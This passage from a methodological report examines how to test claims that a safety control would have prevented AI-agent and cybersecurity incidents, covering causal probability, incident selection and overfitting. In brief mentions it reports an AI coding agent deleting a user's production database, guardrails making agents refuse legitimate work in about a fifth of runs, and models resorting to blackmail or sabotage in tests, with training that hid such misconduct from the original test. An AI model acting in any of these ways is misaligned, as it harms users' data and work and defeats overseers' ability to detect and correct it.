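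This claim is much narrower than the original. It does not cover a deletion that reaches the live data when the user publishes the app, or the loss of work in the development database. But someone could disprove it, for instance by finding a password in the project's files that lets the agent into production. The 24-hour period is arbitrary, and a reviewer might reasonably want a week, but whoever makes the claim needs to pick the period before running any test.

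### The probability of necessity

An AI agent may act differently each time it meets the same situation, so even a precise claim is better expressed as a probability than as a plain "would have". The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a suitable one, the *probability of necessity*. In the wording of *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), it is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both the cause and the outcome were present. In a prevention claim the "cause" is the absence of the control, so the definition becomes:

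probability of necessity = P(no harm with the control, given that the control was absent and the harm occurred)

Nobody can directly observe whether a control would have prevented an incident, because no case happens both with and without the control. But the observed rates of harm with and without the control set limits on the probability that it would have. The limits hold if the comparison is unconfounded, meaning that the cases with the control would have fared the same as the others if they had not had it. Random assignment would achieve this. Jin Tian and Pearl give the formulas in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013).

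Suppose that harm occurs in 4 per cent of cases without the control and 1 per cent of cases with it. Out of 10,000 cases, 400 would end in harm without the control and 100 with it. At most 100 of the original 400 can be among those that the control fails to save, so it saves at least 300 of them:

lower bound = 1 − 1%/4% = 1 − 1/4 = 75%

The upper bound is 100 per cent. It would apply if the control prevented harm in all 400 cases but caused harm in 100 others that would have gone well without it. An automatic brake, for example, might prevent every collision of one kind but cause some of another by stopping too suddenly. If the control never causes harm, the probability of necessity is exactly 75 per cent. With these rates, a higher figure would mean that the control had caused some harm, so it would not indicate a better control.

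The 75 per cent is an average over all harmful cases, and the figure for a particular incident can be very different depending on its details. Suppose a harm can come about by 20 equally common routes and a control completely closes one of them. The control would certainly have prevented an incident that took that route, but it reduces overall harm by only 5 per cent, or less if people switch to other routes.

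A control's effect on future risk is separate from the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the control would have prevented a harm that occurred without it. In the example, where 4 per cent of cases end in harm without the control and 1 per cent with it, the probability of necessity is at least 75 per cent, and the control averts 300 harmful cases in 10,000. If the rates were 0.04 and 0.01 per cent, the lower bound would still be 75 per cent, but the control would avert only 3 harmful cases in 10,000. Tian and Pearl also give bounds for the probability that a case that had the control and ended well would have ended in harm without it. At the original rates, that probability is between 3.0 and 4.0 per cent. People arguing over the same control could therefore accurately quote 75 per cent to support it after an incident or 4 per cent to support its removal after a quiet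 year.

Teams that install a control may also be more careful in other ways, so the difference between the two rates may come from that care rather than from the control. It could also be due to chance if the samples are small. Eight harmful cases in 200 without the control and two in 200 with it give the same rates of 4 and 1 per cent, but with so few harmful cases, that difference could arise even if the control does nothing.

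### Where the rates can come from

A single incident can't establish the rate of harm with a control or without it. The Replit deletion is one case of harm without the control, which here is separate databases. We can't tell from it how many similar sessions there were in which an agent had the same access and deleted nothing, so the rate without the control could be one in ten or one in a million. The incident also includes no session with the control. Adding more incidents of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would also be cases of harm without the control.

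Knowledge of how a control works can sometimes fill the gap. If the production database rejects every command from the agent, the rate of harm with the control is close to zero for the narrow outcome described above. The lower bound is then close to 100 per cent, unless the rate without the control is also tiny. The narrow claim about Replit is therefore convincing after only one deletion, but the evidence for it comes from the design of the database and not from the incident. For a filter or a monitor that catches some attacks and misses others, researchers cannot work out the rate from the design. They have to estimate it, for example by replaying the incident many times with and without the control.

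A risk model can also provide the probability that a control would have prevented an incident. In July 2018 a drilling contractor, VC Tech, struck a gas main in Sun Prairie, Wisconsin, and the explosion killed one person. Two government agencies blamed the contractor's failure to notify the hotline that arranges for buried pipes to be marked. VC Tech had relied on marks made for another company, which it said were wrong, though nobody could confirm this. In *A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety*, Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth (2022) entered the evidence into a model with 23 linked variables, including the terrain, the marking and the digging. They estimated an 89.6 per cent probability that notifying the hotline would have prevented the strike, given that the strike happened. This is a probability of necessity. They got a single figure instead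 of a range because their model assumes that any chance factors it does not explain are drawn afresh in the imagined version of events.

Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues describe this result as a fall in the probability of a hit from 25.75 to 10.39 per cent. The comparison is misleading because 25.75 per cent is the chance of a hit before the outcome is known, while 10.39 per cent takes into account that a hit occurred. Estimating how much notifications would reduce the risk of a hit in future digging requires the chance of a hit with a notification before the outcome is known.

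The model is more useful for comparing claims. The company that had marked the pipes argued that careful digging could have avoided the accident even if the marks were wrong. With wrong marks, the model gives a 68 per cent chance of a hit. Digging a small test hole first and then keeping clear of the pipe lowers that only to 61 per cent, whereas a notification would have lowered it to 12 per cent. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues advise investigators to rely on such contrasts more than on any single figure, because the accuracy of every figure depends on the model's causal assumptions.

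## Choosing the incidents

A reviewer needs many incidents to estimate how often a control would have prevented a kind of harm, and the choice of incidents can decide the result. A vendor who picks five incidents that its product would have stopped can truthfully report a perfect record. The remedy is to start from an *incident pool*, the full set of past incidents from which the reviewer draws test cases. But even a pool that nobody chose to make a product look good can mislead, because people hear about failures far more often than successes.

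### What a pool of known failures leaves out

Incident databases mostly contain cases in which the existing safeguards failed. Suppose a company's AI agents issue 100 dangerous commands in a year. A permission rule blocks 95 of them, and the other five destroy data. A review of those five incidents will show that the rule stopped none of them and that a proposed alarm would have caught four. But if the alarm would have caught only 50 of the 95 commands that the rule blocked, it would stop just 54 of the 100 on its own, far fewer than the rule. The five incidents are therefore a fair test of the alarm as an addition to the rule, but a very poor test of it as a replacement.

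Many failures never become public. Verizon's *2010 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 141 breaches that Verizon and the US Secret Service investigated in 2009. About two-thirds of the victims had not disclosed the breach or never would. A company's internal records have gaps too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. A set of incidents drawn only from monitoring alerts would omit these, and a new monitor may well miss the same ones.

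When an AI failure does become public, the record often lacks the detail needed to judge whether a control would have prevented it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports. In 2023 the database's editors began to tag official responses from the companies that had built or used the system, hoping for technical explanations. Only 5.8 per cent of new incidents since then have an official response. A reviewer who accepts only well-documented incidents will therefore get an unusual selection. For example, the paper describes a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind a self-driving car's fatal collision with a pedestrian. That was possible because public agencies investigate transport accidents and publish what they find, which they seldom do when a chatbot or a coding agent fails.

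### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry shows how much even a careful catalogue depends on its sources. Kumar and colleagues, who froze its contents in September 2026, searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates, and removing 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needed a working link and a quotation that established the event, and they set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked them all. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would have agreed independently.

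For 390 of the 487 records (80 per cent), the sources contain no information about how the controls performed. The other 97 are unlikely to be typical, because in those cases someone had a reason to describe the controls.

The share of records with realised harm also depends heavily on who publishes them. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31 per cent, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent (67 of 166). Each figure reflects a different mixture of real losses and researchers' demonstrations, so no single one is correct.

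Such a mixture can look like evidence that a control works. In the same 336 records, 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems involved realised harm, compared with 8 per cent of those about systems in which a person has to confirm important actions. The gap mostly reflects how the records reached the registry and provides almost no evidence about approval steps, though a company selling approval tools could present it as a nearly sevenfold reduction in harm. Of the 25 records about systems with an approval step, 23 come from researchers who found or demonstrated a weakness, and such records hardly ever involve harm, whatever the system. The other two come from attacks or failures in actual use, and both involved harm. For fully autonomous systems, 33 of 59 records come from actual use, and 30 of those involved harm.

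Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate how well controls work, partly because there are few reports about controls that held. They also have no count of how often agents ran, with or without trouble, and no matched systems to compare. They declined despite a commercial reason to publish a flattering estimate, since their employer sells security products for AI agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

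### Counting "avoidable" breaches

Redmondmag's *Verizon Security Report* (2012) reported that Verizon had studied 855 breaches and concluded that "simple and intermediate controls" could have avoided 97 per cent of them. Verizon's *2012 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2012) does include the 97 per cent in a summary of all 855 breaches, although the accompanying text says that most were avoidable "(at least in hindsight)". However, the chart behind the figure covers only Verizon's own 90 cases. Police forces and other agencies contributed the other 765.

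According to the chart, the recommended preventive measures were simple and cheap for 63 per cent of breaches, intermediate for 31 per cent, difficult and expensive for 3 per cent, and unknown for 3 per cent. The first two categories total 94 per cent, so the headline figure apparently either leaves out the unknown cases or counts them as avoidable.

The judges were Verizon's analysts. They gathered data during each investigation, completed the record after the case had closed, and passed it to colleagues on the same team for review. They knew how each breach had happened, and they worked for a company that sells security services. The chart covers the cost of the measures they recommended, not the probability that those measures would have worked. The analysts could recommend a different measure for each breach, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't apply to any particular control. With a long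 enough list of affordable measures, at least one will fit almost any breach, as in the earlier example of twenty candidate controls.

The figure still supports the modest conclusion that most of Verizon's clients fell to attacks for which known and affordable defences existed. Verizon is more careful in the body of the report than in the summary. It does not claim that its sample represents all breaches, and it concedes that the attackers might have used other tactics against a better-defended victim.

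Two earlier editions give similar figures. In Verizon's *2008 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2008), investigators concluded that "reasonable" controls could have avoided 87 per cent of breaches. Verizon (2011) classed the preventive measures for 96 per cent of breaches as simple or intermediate. Both the criterion and the mix of clients changed between editions, so the rise from 87 to 97 per cent doesn't show that breaches became easier to avoid. The evidence for the 2008 figure was also weaker, because it covered cases going back to 2004 and Verizon relied on interviews with the investigators where the files were no longer available. In the same edition, Verizon advises that basic controls will make criminals more likely to pass over an organisation in favour of an easier target. A breach can therefore be avoidable for one organisation even if avoiding it only diverts the criminals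 to another.

None of these percentages accounts for *exposure*, the number of occasions on which a breach could have happened. A finding that 82 per cent of breached companies lacked a proper firewall is striking only if most other companies had one. Verizon made this kind of comparison in 2011, using the payment-card industry's security standard. Of the organisations breached in 2010, 18 per cent met the standard's firewall requirement at the time of the breach, compared with 46 per cent of the clients whose initial compliance Verizon assessed.

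If breaches are rare and the two groups are otherwise alike, these shares give an estimate of how the risk with a firewall compares with the risk without one. It is the odds of having a firewall among the breached organisations, divided by the odds among the others:

(18/82) ÷ (46/54) ≈ 0.26

A proper firewall would then cut the risk of a breach by about 74 per cent. By the formula for the probability of necessity, it would have prevented at least 74 per cent of the breaches at organisations that lacked one. But the same calculation for another requirement, encrypting card data sent over public networks, gives an absurd result. Of the breached organisations, 89 per cent met it, compared with 63 per cent of the clients:

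(89/11) ÷ (63/37) ≈ 4.8

The two groups probably differ in other ways, which is a much more plausible explanation than encryption making a breach almost five times as likely. Verizon notes that its breach cases included more small retailers, hotels and restaurants than before, and that hardware and software makers were increasingly handling encryption themselves. Small businesses that bought such products may have had good encryption but few other security controls. If the groups are that different, the 74 per cent figure for firewalls is unreliable too. The comparison was still worth making, because a list of breached organisations alone would not have revealed this problem.

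### Forming the pool

A reviewer should write the rule for including incidents before anyone works out which ones the control would have stopped. The rule names the sources, the period, the type of system and the type of harm. For a control on coding agents, it might be "every event from January 2025 to June 2026 in the AI Incident Database or the Agent Incident Registry in which an AI coding agent deleted or altered data that its user wanted to keep". A single source can supply enough incidents to change the result, so repeating the count without the largest source is a useful check.

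The rule also has to define an incident, because definitions differ between databases and laws. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definitions used by the OECD and the EU's AI Act require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also includes events that nearly caused harm. EchoLeak, which affected no customer, could therefore count as an incident under the database's definition but not under the other two.

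The reviewer then includes every incident that meets the rule, as the driverless-car company Waymo did with every fatal crash in one area. If the record of an incident has too little detail to judge, the reviewer keeps the incident in the pool and marks its result as unknown.

Some past incidents could not happen on the system the control is meant to protect, and deciding which ones gives the reviewer another chance to favour the control. RiskLens, a tool built by Tang and colleagues, originally compared a product with an incident on eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the scale of operation. People judging relevance wanted more information, so after 21 people had tried the tool, the researchers added 13 features, including existing safeguards. Existing safeguards matter for prevention claims because, if a platform already separates its databases, a new control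 deserves no credit for stopping a deletion that the separation would have stopped anyway.

An incident from a different field can still be relevant. The RiskLens tool matched a digital wallet with an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations, since both products hold sensitive data. But the evidence for such matches is limited. Tang and colleagues trained the tool on relevance scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and also used GPT-4o to evaluate most of the results. GPT-4o's choices agreed with a human rater's on 86 per cent of a sample of 50 comparisons, so they seem sensible to a person, but this does not show that a product will fail in the way its matched incident did. A tool like this is useful for finding incidents that a keyword search would miss, but decisions to exclude an incident are safer when made by someone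 who does not know how the control would have performed on it.

In an invented example, a vendor sells a tool that makes a coding agent ask for approval before it runs a delete command, and lists five past incidents that it says the tool would have stopped. A reviewer applies the rule above and finds 17 records, three of which are duplicates. The remaining 14 incidents include the vendor's five and nine that the vendor did not list.

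| Incidents that meet the rule | Number | Stopped by the tool | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's list | 5 | 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent overwrites data without using a delete command | 4 | 0 | 5 of 9 |
| The agent runs a script that deletes the data | 2 | 0 | 5 of 11 |
| The tool halts a data transfer halfway, and more data is lost | 1 | 0 (made worse) | 5 of 12 |
| The record is too thin to judge | 2 | Unknown | 5 of 14 |

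The tool would have stopped 36 per cent of the incidents, or 50 per cent if it would also have stopped both of the unclear ones. The incident it would have made worse should be reported separately, because a count of successes doesn't distinguish it from incidents the tool would merely have failed to stop. With only 14 incidents, the tool's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 61 per cent, even if they were a random sample of all such incidents. And if the vendor designed the tool around the five incidents on its list, 5 of 14 is still too high an estimate.

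Related incidents need labels, just as repeated reports do. Suppose one attacker uses the same malicious software package against 40 companies, and ten unrelated incidents have one victim each. A control that blocks only that package would have protected 40 of the 50 victims (80 per cent) but stopped only 1 of the 11 separate attacks (9 per cent). The first figure measures the past harm the control would have averted, and the second is the better guide to whether it will stop a new kind of attack. Related incidents are common, and many of the breaches in Verizon's 2010 report shared a perpetrator or an internet address. Kumar and colleagues give each attack campaign one record however many victims it had, but Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures as an unsolved problem. A reviewer who labels each campaign can report both figures.

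The pool so far contains only failures, so the reviewer should add near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't because of luck or another safeguard. In the earlier example, these would include the 95 commands that the permission rule blocked. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. A reviewer will therefore usually need a company's own logs.

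Records of ordinary operation show how much activity the incidents arose from and how often the control would interfere with work that was going well. Suppose the 14 incidents arose in 100,000 sessions with coding agents, and the approval tool would have interrupted 30,000 of those sessions. It would have prevented five losses and interrupted 6,000 sessions for each one. A customer can weigh that against the value of the data, but couldn't do so with only "5 of 5" or even "5 of 14".

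## Allowing for controls designed after the incidents

The approval tool in the last example would have stopped all five incidents on the vendor's list, but none of the other seven with records clear enough to judge. We should expect this if the vendor designed the tool after reading about those five. A designer who knows how an incident unfolded can keep adjusting a control until it would have stopped that incident, so even a bad control is almost guaranteed a perfect score on the incidents used to design it.

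### Why a good fit proves little

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write safety rules for AI agents from examples of dangerous tasks. Some rules for an agent in a simulated household were too narrow. For instance, a rule against putting a metal fork in the microwave may miss other dangerous objects. This is *overfitting*, which means matching the details of particular cases instead of the pattern behind them. Other rules were so broad that they lead to false alarms, such as a warning that a microwave may cause a fire. Either rule would have stopped an incident with a fork, and so would a sensible rule about metal, so we can't use that incident to decide which rule to adopt.

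Philosophers have long argued over whether facts can support a theory that someone built to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person's prediction of the last toss. Someone who designs a control after reading the incident reports is in the same position as the first person.

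Fitting a rule to known data is sometimes sound. In an example from Colin Howson, someone repeatedly draws a ticket from an urn, notes its colour and puts it back. If 30 per cent of a large number of draws are black, it is reasonable to conclude that about 30 per cent of the tickets are black. That conclusion comes entirely from the data, but the data were used to estimate only one number. A team is in a similar position when it sets an alarm's threshold from thousands of logged events, but not when it reads five incident reports and can write any rule it likes. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting known data is a fault only when the method does not guard against overfitting.

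### The arithmetic of five out of five

Luck can produce a perfect record even if nobody tailors a control to the incidents. Suppose a control has an even chance of stopping each of five incidents. Its chance of stopping all five is:

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%

Now suppose a team tries 20 such controls and keeps the best one. If the controls succeed and fail independently, the chance that at least one stops all five incidents is:

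1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 47%

The chance that at least one control stops four or more incidents is 98 per cent. Whichever control is chosen will still stop only half of future incidents. Real candidates are rarely independent. Twenty versions of one filter will mostly stop or miss the same incidents, which brings the 47 per cent down towards 3 per cent.

Stopping five out of five incidents is weak evidence that a control works, even if the team specified that single control beforehand. A control that stops 55 per cent of incidents has a 5 per cent chance of stopping five in a row, so at 95 per cent confidence, a perfect score rules out only success rates below about 55 per cent. Raising this lower bound to 90 per cent requires 29 successes in a row. If the team tried 20 independent controls and reported only the best, the lower bound for five out of five falls to about 30 per cent.

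These calculations assume that the team did not use the five incidents to design the controls. If the team kept revising a control until it stopped all five, no one can calculate its real success rate from that score.

### The same problem in finance

Investors backtest a strategy by simulating how it would have performed on past prices. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated how easily a worthless strategy can pass a backtest. They used the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free asset by the variability of its returns. If a researcher tries 10 strategies with a true ratio of zero on one year of data, the best will have a ratio of 1.57 on average. With five years of data, 45 such strategies are enough to produce a best ratio of about 1.

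Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random prices and searched thousands of monthly trading rules, which differed in details such as the day of purchase and the holding period. The best rule had a ratio of 1.27. A statistical test that did not account for the search gave a probability of less than 1 per cent that the rule's true ratio was below zero, even though the prices contained no pattern.

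They compare hiding failed trials to a well-known fraud. An adviser emails 3,200 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. The adviser then drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and does the same with the rest each month. After five months, 100 people have received five correct forecasts in a row.

The comparison with safety controls is imperfect because these calculations assume strategies with no merit, whereas most controls do some good. Searching through trading rules also takes much less work than judging controls against incidents by hand, although AI systems can now write and test safety rules automatically. But a reviewer may have only five incidents, compared with an investor's thousands of daily prices, so it takes far fewer attempts to find a control that fits them all.

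### Rules made from agents' failures

AIR is a system that lets AI agents respond to their own incidents. After an incident, the agent writes a guardrail, a rule for blocking similar plans in future. Xiao and colleagues tested the guardrails over three rounds. On 100 risky household tasks, incidents fell from 67 in the first round, before any guardrails existed, to 5 in the second and 2 in the third. On 100 coding tasks, they fell from 54 to 6 to 0.

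Xiao and colleagues conclude that the guardrails "generalize beyond individual tasks", but their experiment does not show how the guardrails would perform on new tasks. They sampled the tasks once and write that these "are executed across three rounds", so the later rounds apparently reused the tasks that had produced the guardrails. The fall from 67 incidents to 5 therefore mainly shows that the guardrails prevented repeats. The household agent did end up with only 11 guardrails for 67 incidents, which is some evidence that the guardrails apply beyond single incidents.

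In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived 15 guardrails from 461 recorded failures of coding agents on 282 tasks, then tested them on 100 tasks not used to design them, with three runs per task for each condition. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as unsafe commands or invented results, fell from 69.0 per cent without the guardrails to 26.7 per cent with them. In 33 of the 100 tasks, abnormal behaviour occurred both with and without the guardrails. The guardrails also made the agent refuse or abandon legitimate work in 19.3 per cent of runs.

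This is a fall of 61 per cent, compared with 93 per cent between AIR's first two rounds. The agents, tasks and definitions of failure all differ, so we can't attribute the gap to the reuse of tasks. Dai and Wang's result may also somewhat overstate the guardrails' benefit, because the reviewers could tell which runs had guardrails, and the test tasks came from the same collection as the others, with a deliberately planted problem in each. Even so, it is much better evidence about future failures than AIR's three rounds.

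Some gains disappear on new tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied automatic revision of an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and control logic around its language model). The average success rate rose from 67.6 to 69.7 per cent when the same tasks were used for revision and scoring, but stayed at 63.2 per cent on 34 tasks not used in the revision. The original gain was small and concerned ability, not safety. However, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also reports that earlier studies found that such gains shrank or vanished on new tasks.

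Designing a control around a known failure can also make that failure a poor test of the control. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude on invented dilemmas similar to those in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail or sabotage. The best version of this training cut misconduct on the original test from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent, but did not reduce it in separate audits. The researchers warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without greatly reducing it. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people on ethical problems, worked about as well on the original test and better in the audits.

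### A ledger of 118 failures

The best record of what happens after a fix comes from *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), a six-week study of mistakes made by three AI tools that edited one person's collection of documents and scripts. Of 118 failures, 39 recurred after the fix, 8 did not, and 71 could not be classified. Of those 71, 53 were fixed less than seven days before the study ended, and the records did not show whether the other 18 recurred.

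Of the 47 failures with a known outcome, 83 per cent recurred. That figure is probably too high, because a recurrence counted immediately, but a failure counted as not recurring only after at least a week without a recurrence. Depending on the unknown cases, the true share could be anywhere from 33 to 93 per cent. The figure also doesn't measure how often controls fail, because in 57 cases the fix only corrected the affected document, without adding a rule or check, and a recurrence meant another failure of the same kind, not necessarily an identical one.

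The most common failure in the ledger was outdated documentation. On 24 September, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added an automatic check for files that have to change together. Then some documents gave the wrong number of scripts, which led to new checks on 3 October. After that, documents referred to scripts that no longer existed, which led to another fix on 9 October. Two audits on 14 October found 38 more outdated statements. Each check dealt with the pattern it was written for, but a different form of the same problem appeared within one to nine days. It would still have been true to claim that each check "would have prevented" the failure before it.

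A failure may also stop recurring for reasons other than the fix. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi later recreated five of the failures with a newer model, the agent completed four of the tasks, and in three of them the failure did not occur even without the fix.

### Remedies, from strongest to weakest

The strongest remedy is to freeze the control and wait for new incidents. A *frozen control* is one whose design and settings the team fixed before testing it on the incidents in question. The team publishes the exact version, the date and the rule for including incidents, then counts every later incident that meets the rule. The team cannot have fitted the control to these incidents, because they had not happened when it was frozen. If the team changes a setting, it has a new control and the count starts again. Bailey and colleagues praise two finance researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented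 a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on new data six months later.

The drawback is that collecting new incidents takes time. The Economist (2015) reported the finance researcher Campbell Harvey's view that the only true test of a strategy is whether it works in future, but added that few investors have the patience. The invented pool in the last section had 14 incidents in 18 months. At that rate, collecting the 29 incidents needed for a lower bound of 90 per cent would take about three years, even if the control stopped every one. Attackers may also learn about the control in that time and change their methods.

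A team that can't wait can split past incidents by date, design the control from the earlier ones and test it on the later ones. The later ones are *held-out incidents*, meaning they played no part in designing or choosing the control. Splitting by date is usually safer than splitting at random, which can put two attacks from the same campaign on opposite sides of the split. A team that wants to compare several versions needs a third group. Wang and colleagues, for example, revised the harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version using 10 others, and then scored it on the final 34.

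This method's weakness is that the designers may already know about the later incidents. The Economist gives the example of a researcher who designs a strategy that avoids bank stocks in 2007 and 2008. Similarly, a language model that helps to write a control may have been trained on reports of the later incidents. Replit's designers could not have known about the Claude Code deletion of March 2026, but it is a poor test of separate databases because the agent's task required access to production.

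If the control's designers know all the public incidents, someone who has not seen the control can choose the test cases, preferably from unpublished company records. That person should also write the account of what happened in each case. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that nobody can have falsified older data to suit a hypothesis that did not exist yet. Similarly, an incident report written before anyone proposed the control can't be slanted in its favour, unlike a vendor's later reconstruction.

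The weakest remedy is to disclose how many designs the team tried, including abandoned rules, rejected thresholds and reworded prompts. Disclosure lets readers allow for some of the bias but doesn't remove any of it. For example, they can lower the bound for five out of five from 55 to 30 per cent. Bailey and colleagues argue that nobody can assess the risk of overfitting without this number. It matters even with held-out incidents, because a team that tries 20 versions on the same five held-out incidents and reports the best has the same 47 per cent chance of a meaningless perfect score.

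### When there are too few incidents to hold any out

A team with only five incidents loses a lot by holding out two. It has to design the control from the other three, and even a perfect result on the two gives a lower bound of only 22 per cent.

If a program writes the control from incident reports, the team can hide one of the five incidents from it, generate a control from the other four and test that control on the hidden one. Repeating this for each incident gives five tests. The result measures how well the program writes controls, not how well the final control works. The method doesn't work for human designers, because they can't forget an incident they have read about.

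Another option is to ask someone who has not seen the control to invent variations of the incident. For the fork in the microwave, these might include a spoon, a sheet of foil and a potato, which is harmless. Variations can show that the control is too narrow or too broad. But nobody knows how often each would occur, so the share that the control handles correctly is not an estimate of its future success rate.

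Held-out incidents matter much less for a control such as separate databases, whose design largely guarantees the narrow result. A filter that has to recognise dangerous text has no such guarantee. If its designers have no held-out incidents, they should give no success rate and describe the evidence as it is:

> We designed this filter after the July incident and adjusted it until it blocked the message involved. We have not tested it on any other incident. We finalized the current version on 1 September and will report its result on every incident after that date that meets our published rule.

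## Asking whether the control would have been running and its warning acted on

Even a filter that passes every test on new incidents prevents nothing while it is switched off, and an accurate alarm achieves nothing if nobody responds to it. People who claim that a control would have prevented an incident often take for granted that it would have been running and that someone would have acted on its warning.

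### The conditions behind the claim

An alarm could have prevented an incident only if several conditions held. The organisation could afford the alarm and had installed it. Someone had left it switched on, and it covered the system where the trouble happened. It fired early enough to matter, and someone believed the warning and acted on it. The probability of prevention is the product of the probabilities of these conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones held. With invented figures, in the same order:

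0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 31%

A vendor's test of the alarm provides only the 95 per cent figure. Improving that figure to 99 per cent would raise the result from 31 to 32 per cent, whereas the result would rise to 43 per cent if staff acted on 70 per cent of true alarms instead of half.

Someone making such a claim can legitimately assume some of these conditions if they state them. The phrase "if the alarm had been present" assumes that the alarm was installed, which is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to buy one. But a regulator estimating how many incidents a new product would prevent across an industry can't assume that every company will buy it.

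Controls that block an action without asking anyone depend on fewer conditions than approval steps, which work only if the user reads the request and refuses it. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data whether or not Lemkin was paying attention. They still have to cover the affected app, however, and Replit's first version covered only new apps.

### Target: alarms that nobody acted on

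In late 2013, attackers stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with up to 70 million other customer records. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, identifies points at which Target could have stopped the attackers. It relies mainly on press reports and outside experts, because Target had not yet finished its own investigation.

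Target's FireEye security software raised an alert on 30 November, when the attackers installed the program that would send the card data out of the network. It raised more alerts when they updated the program on 2 and 3 December. Symantec antivirus software had also detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. Target's staff did not act on the FireEye alerts and had not allowed the software to delete malicious programs automatically. The committee's staff concluded that following up the alerts or allowing automatic deletion could have blocked the program.

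The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* reports that the alert had the generic name "malware.binary". Two security experts who had used FireEye's products guessed that Target received hundreds of such alerts a day. They also said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned off automatic deletion because it sometimes mistook legitimate data for malware and interrupted email and web traffic. If they were right about other customers, anyone who claims that automatic deletion would have prevented the theft has to explain why Target would have kept it on.

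Anyone making a claim about the alerts also has to allow for the time a response takes. The US Justice Department warned Target about suspicious card activity on 12 December, and Target removed nearly all the malware from its tills within three days. If it had taken as long after the alert of 30 November, it would have finished on 3 December, a day after card data began to leave the network. That would have ended the theft about twelve days sooner. To prevent the theft entirely, Target would have had to respond faster to a generic alert than it did to the Justice Department's warning.

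Malware also set off alerts at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, almost 60,000 of them in 2013. A company spokeswoman said these made up around 1 per cent or less of the daily entries in the relevant logs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Neiman Marcus missed 60,000 alerts about card hack*. Gizmodo reported that the attackers had given their program almost the same name as the official payment software, and that the automatic blocking feature was off, as at Target.

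### Equifax: a monitor that could not see

The credit-reporting company Equifax had installed a device to inspect its network traffic for signs of attack. In 2017, attackers spent 76 days extracting the personal data of more than 145 million people over encrypted connections, which the device could not inspect throughout the attack because a digital certificate had expired. The US Government Accountability Office's *Data Protection* (2018) says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says the lapse lasted 19 months. The committee also found that Equifax had let over 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

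The committee's Republican staff called the Equifax breach "entirely preventable". But Equifax had already bought a device to inspect encrypted traffic, and someone reviewing an earlier theft of the same kind could easily have concluded that such inspection would have prevented it.

Equifax's response after it renewed the certificate is unusually good evidence about the other conditions, because the staff, the device and the attack were all real. On 29 July, once inspection had restarted, an administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax blocked several of the internet addresses involved and took the affected website offline the next day. This suggests that a working device would have led to action. It doesn't prove that staff would have caught the attack in its first days, when the attackers had run fewer of their roughly 9,000 database queries and there would have been less to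 notice.

Equifax's process for fixing software flaws also failed to reach the system that the attackers breached. According to GAO, the company circulated a warning about the flaw the attackers later used, but the mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for the fix never received it. A scan a week later missed the flaw. Anyone claiming that a patching policy would have prevented the breach would therefore need to specify how the policy finds every vulnerable system.

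### Exchange Online: an alarm that worked

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. According to an official inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US State Department discovered the intrusion through an alarm rule that its security team had written to analyse a log of mailbox access. The rule, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged on 16 June could have been normal. The team investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft that day.

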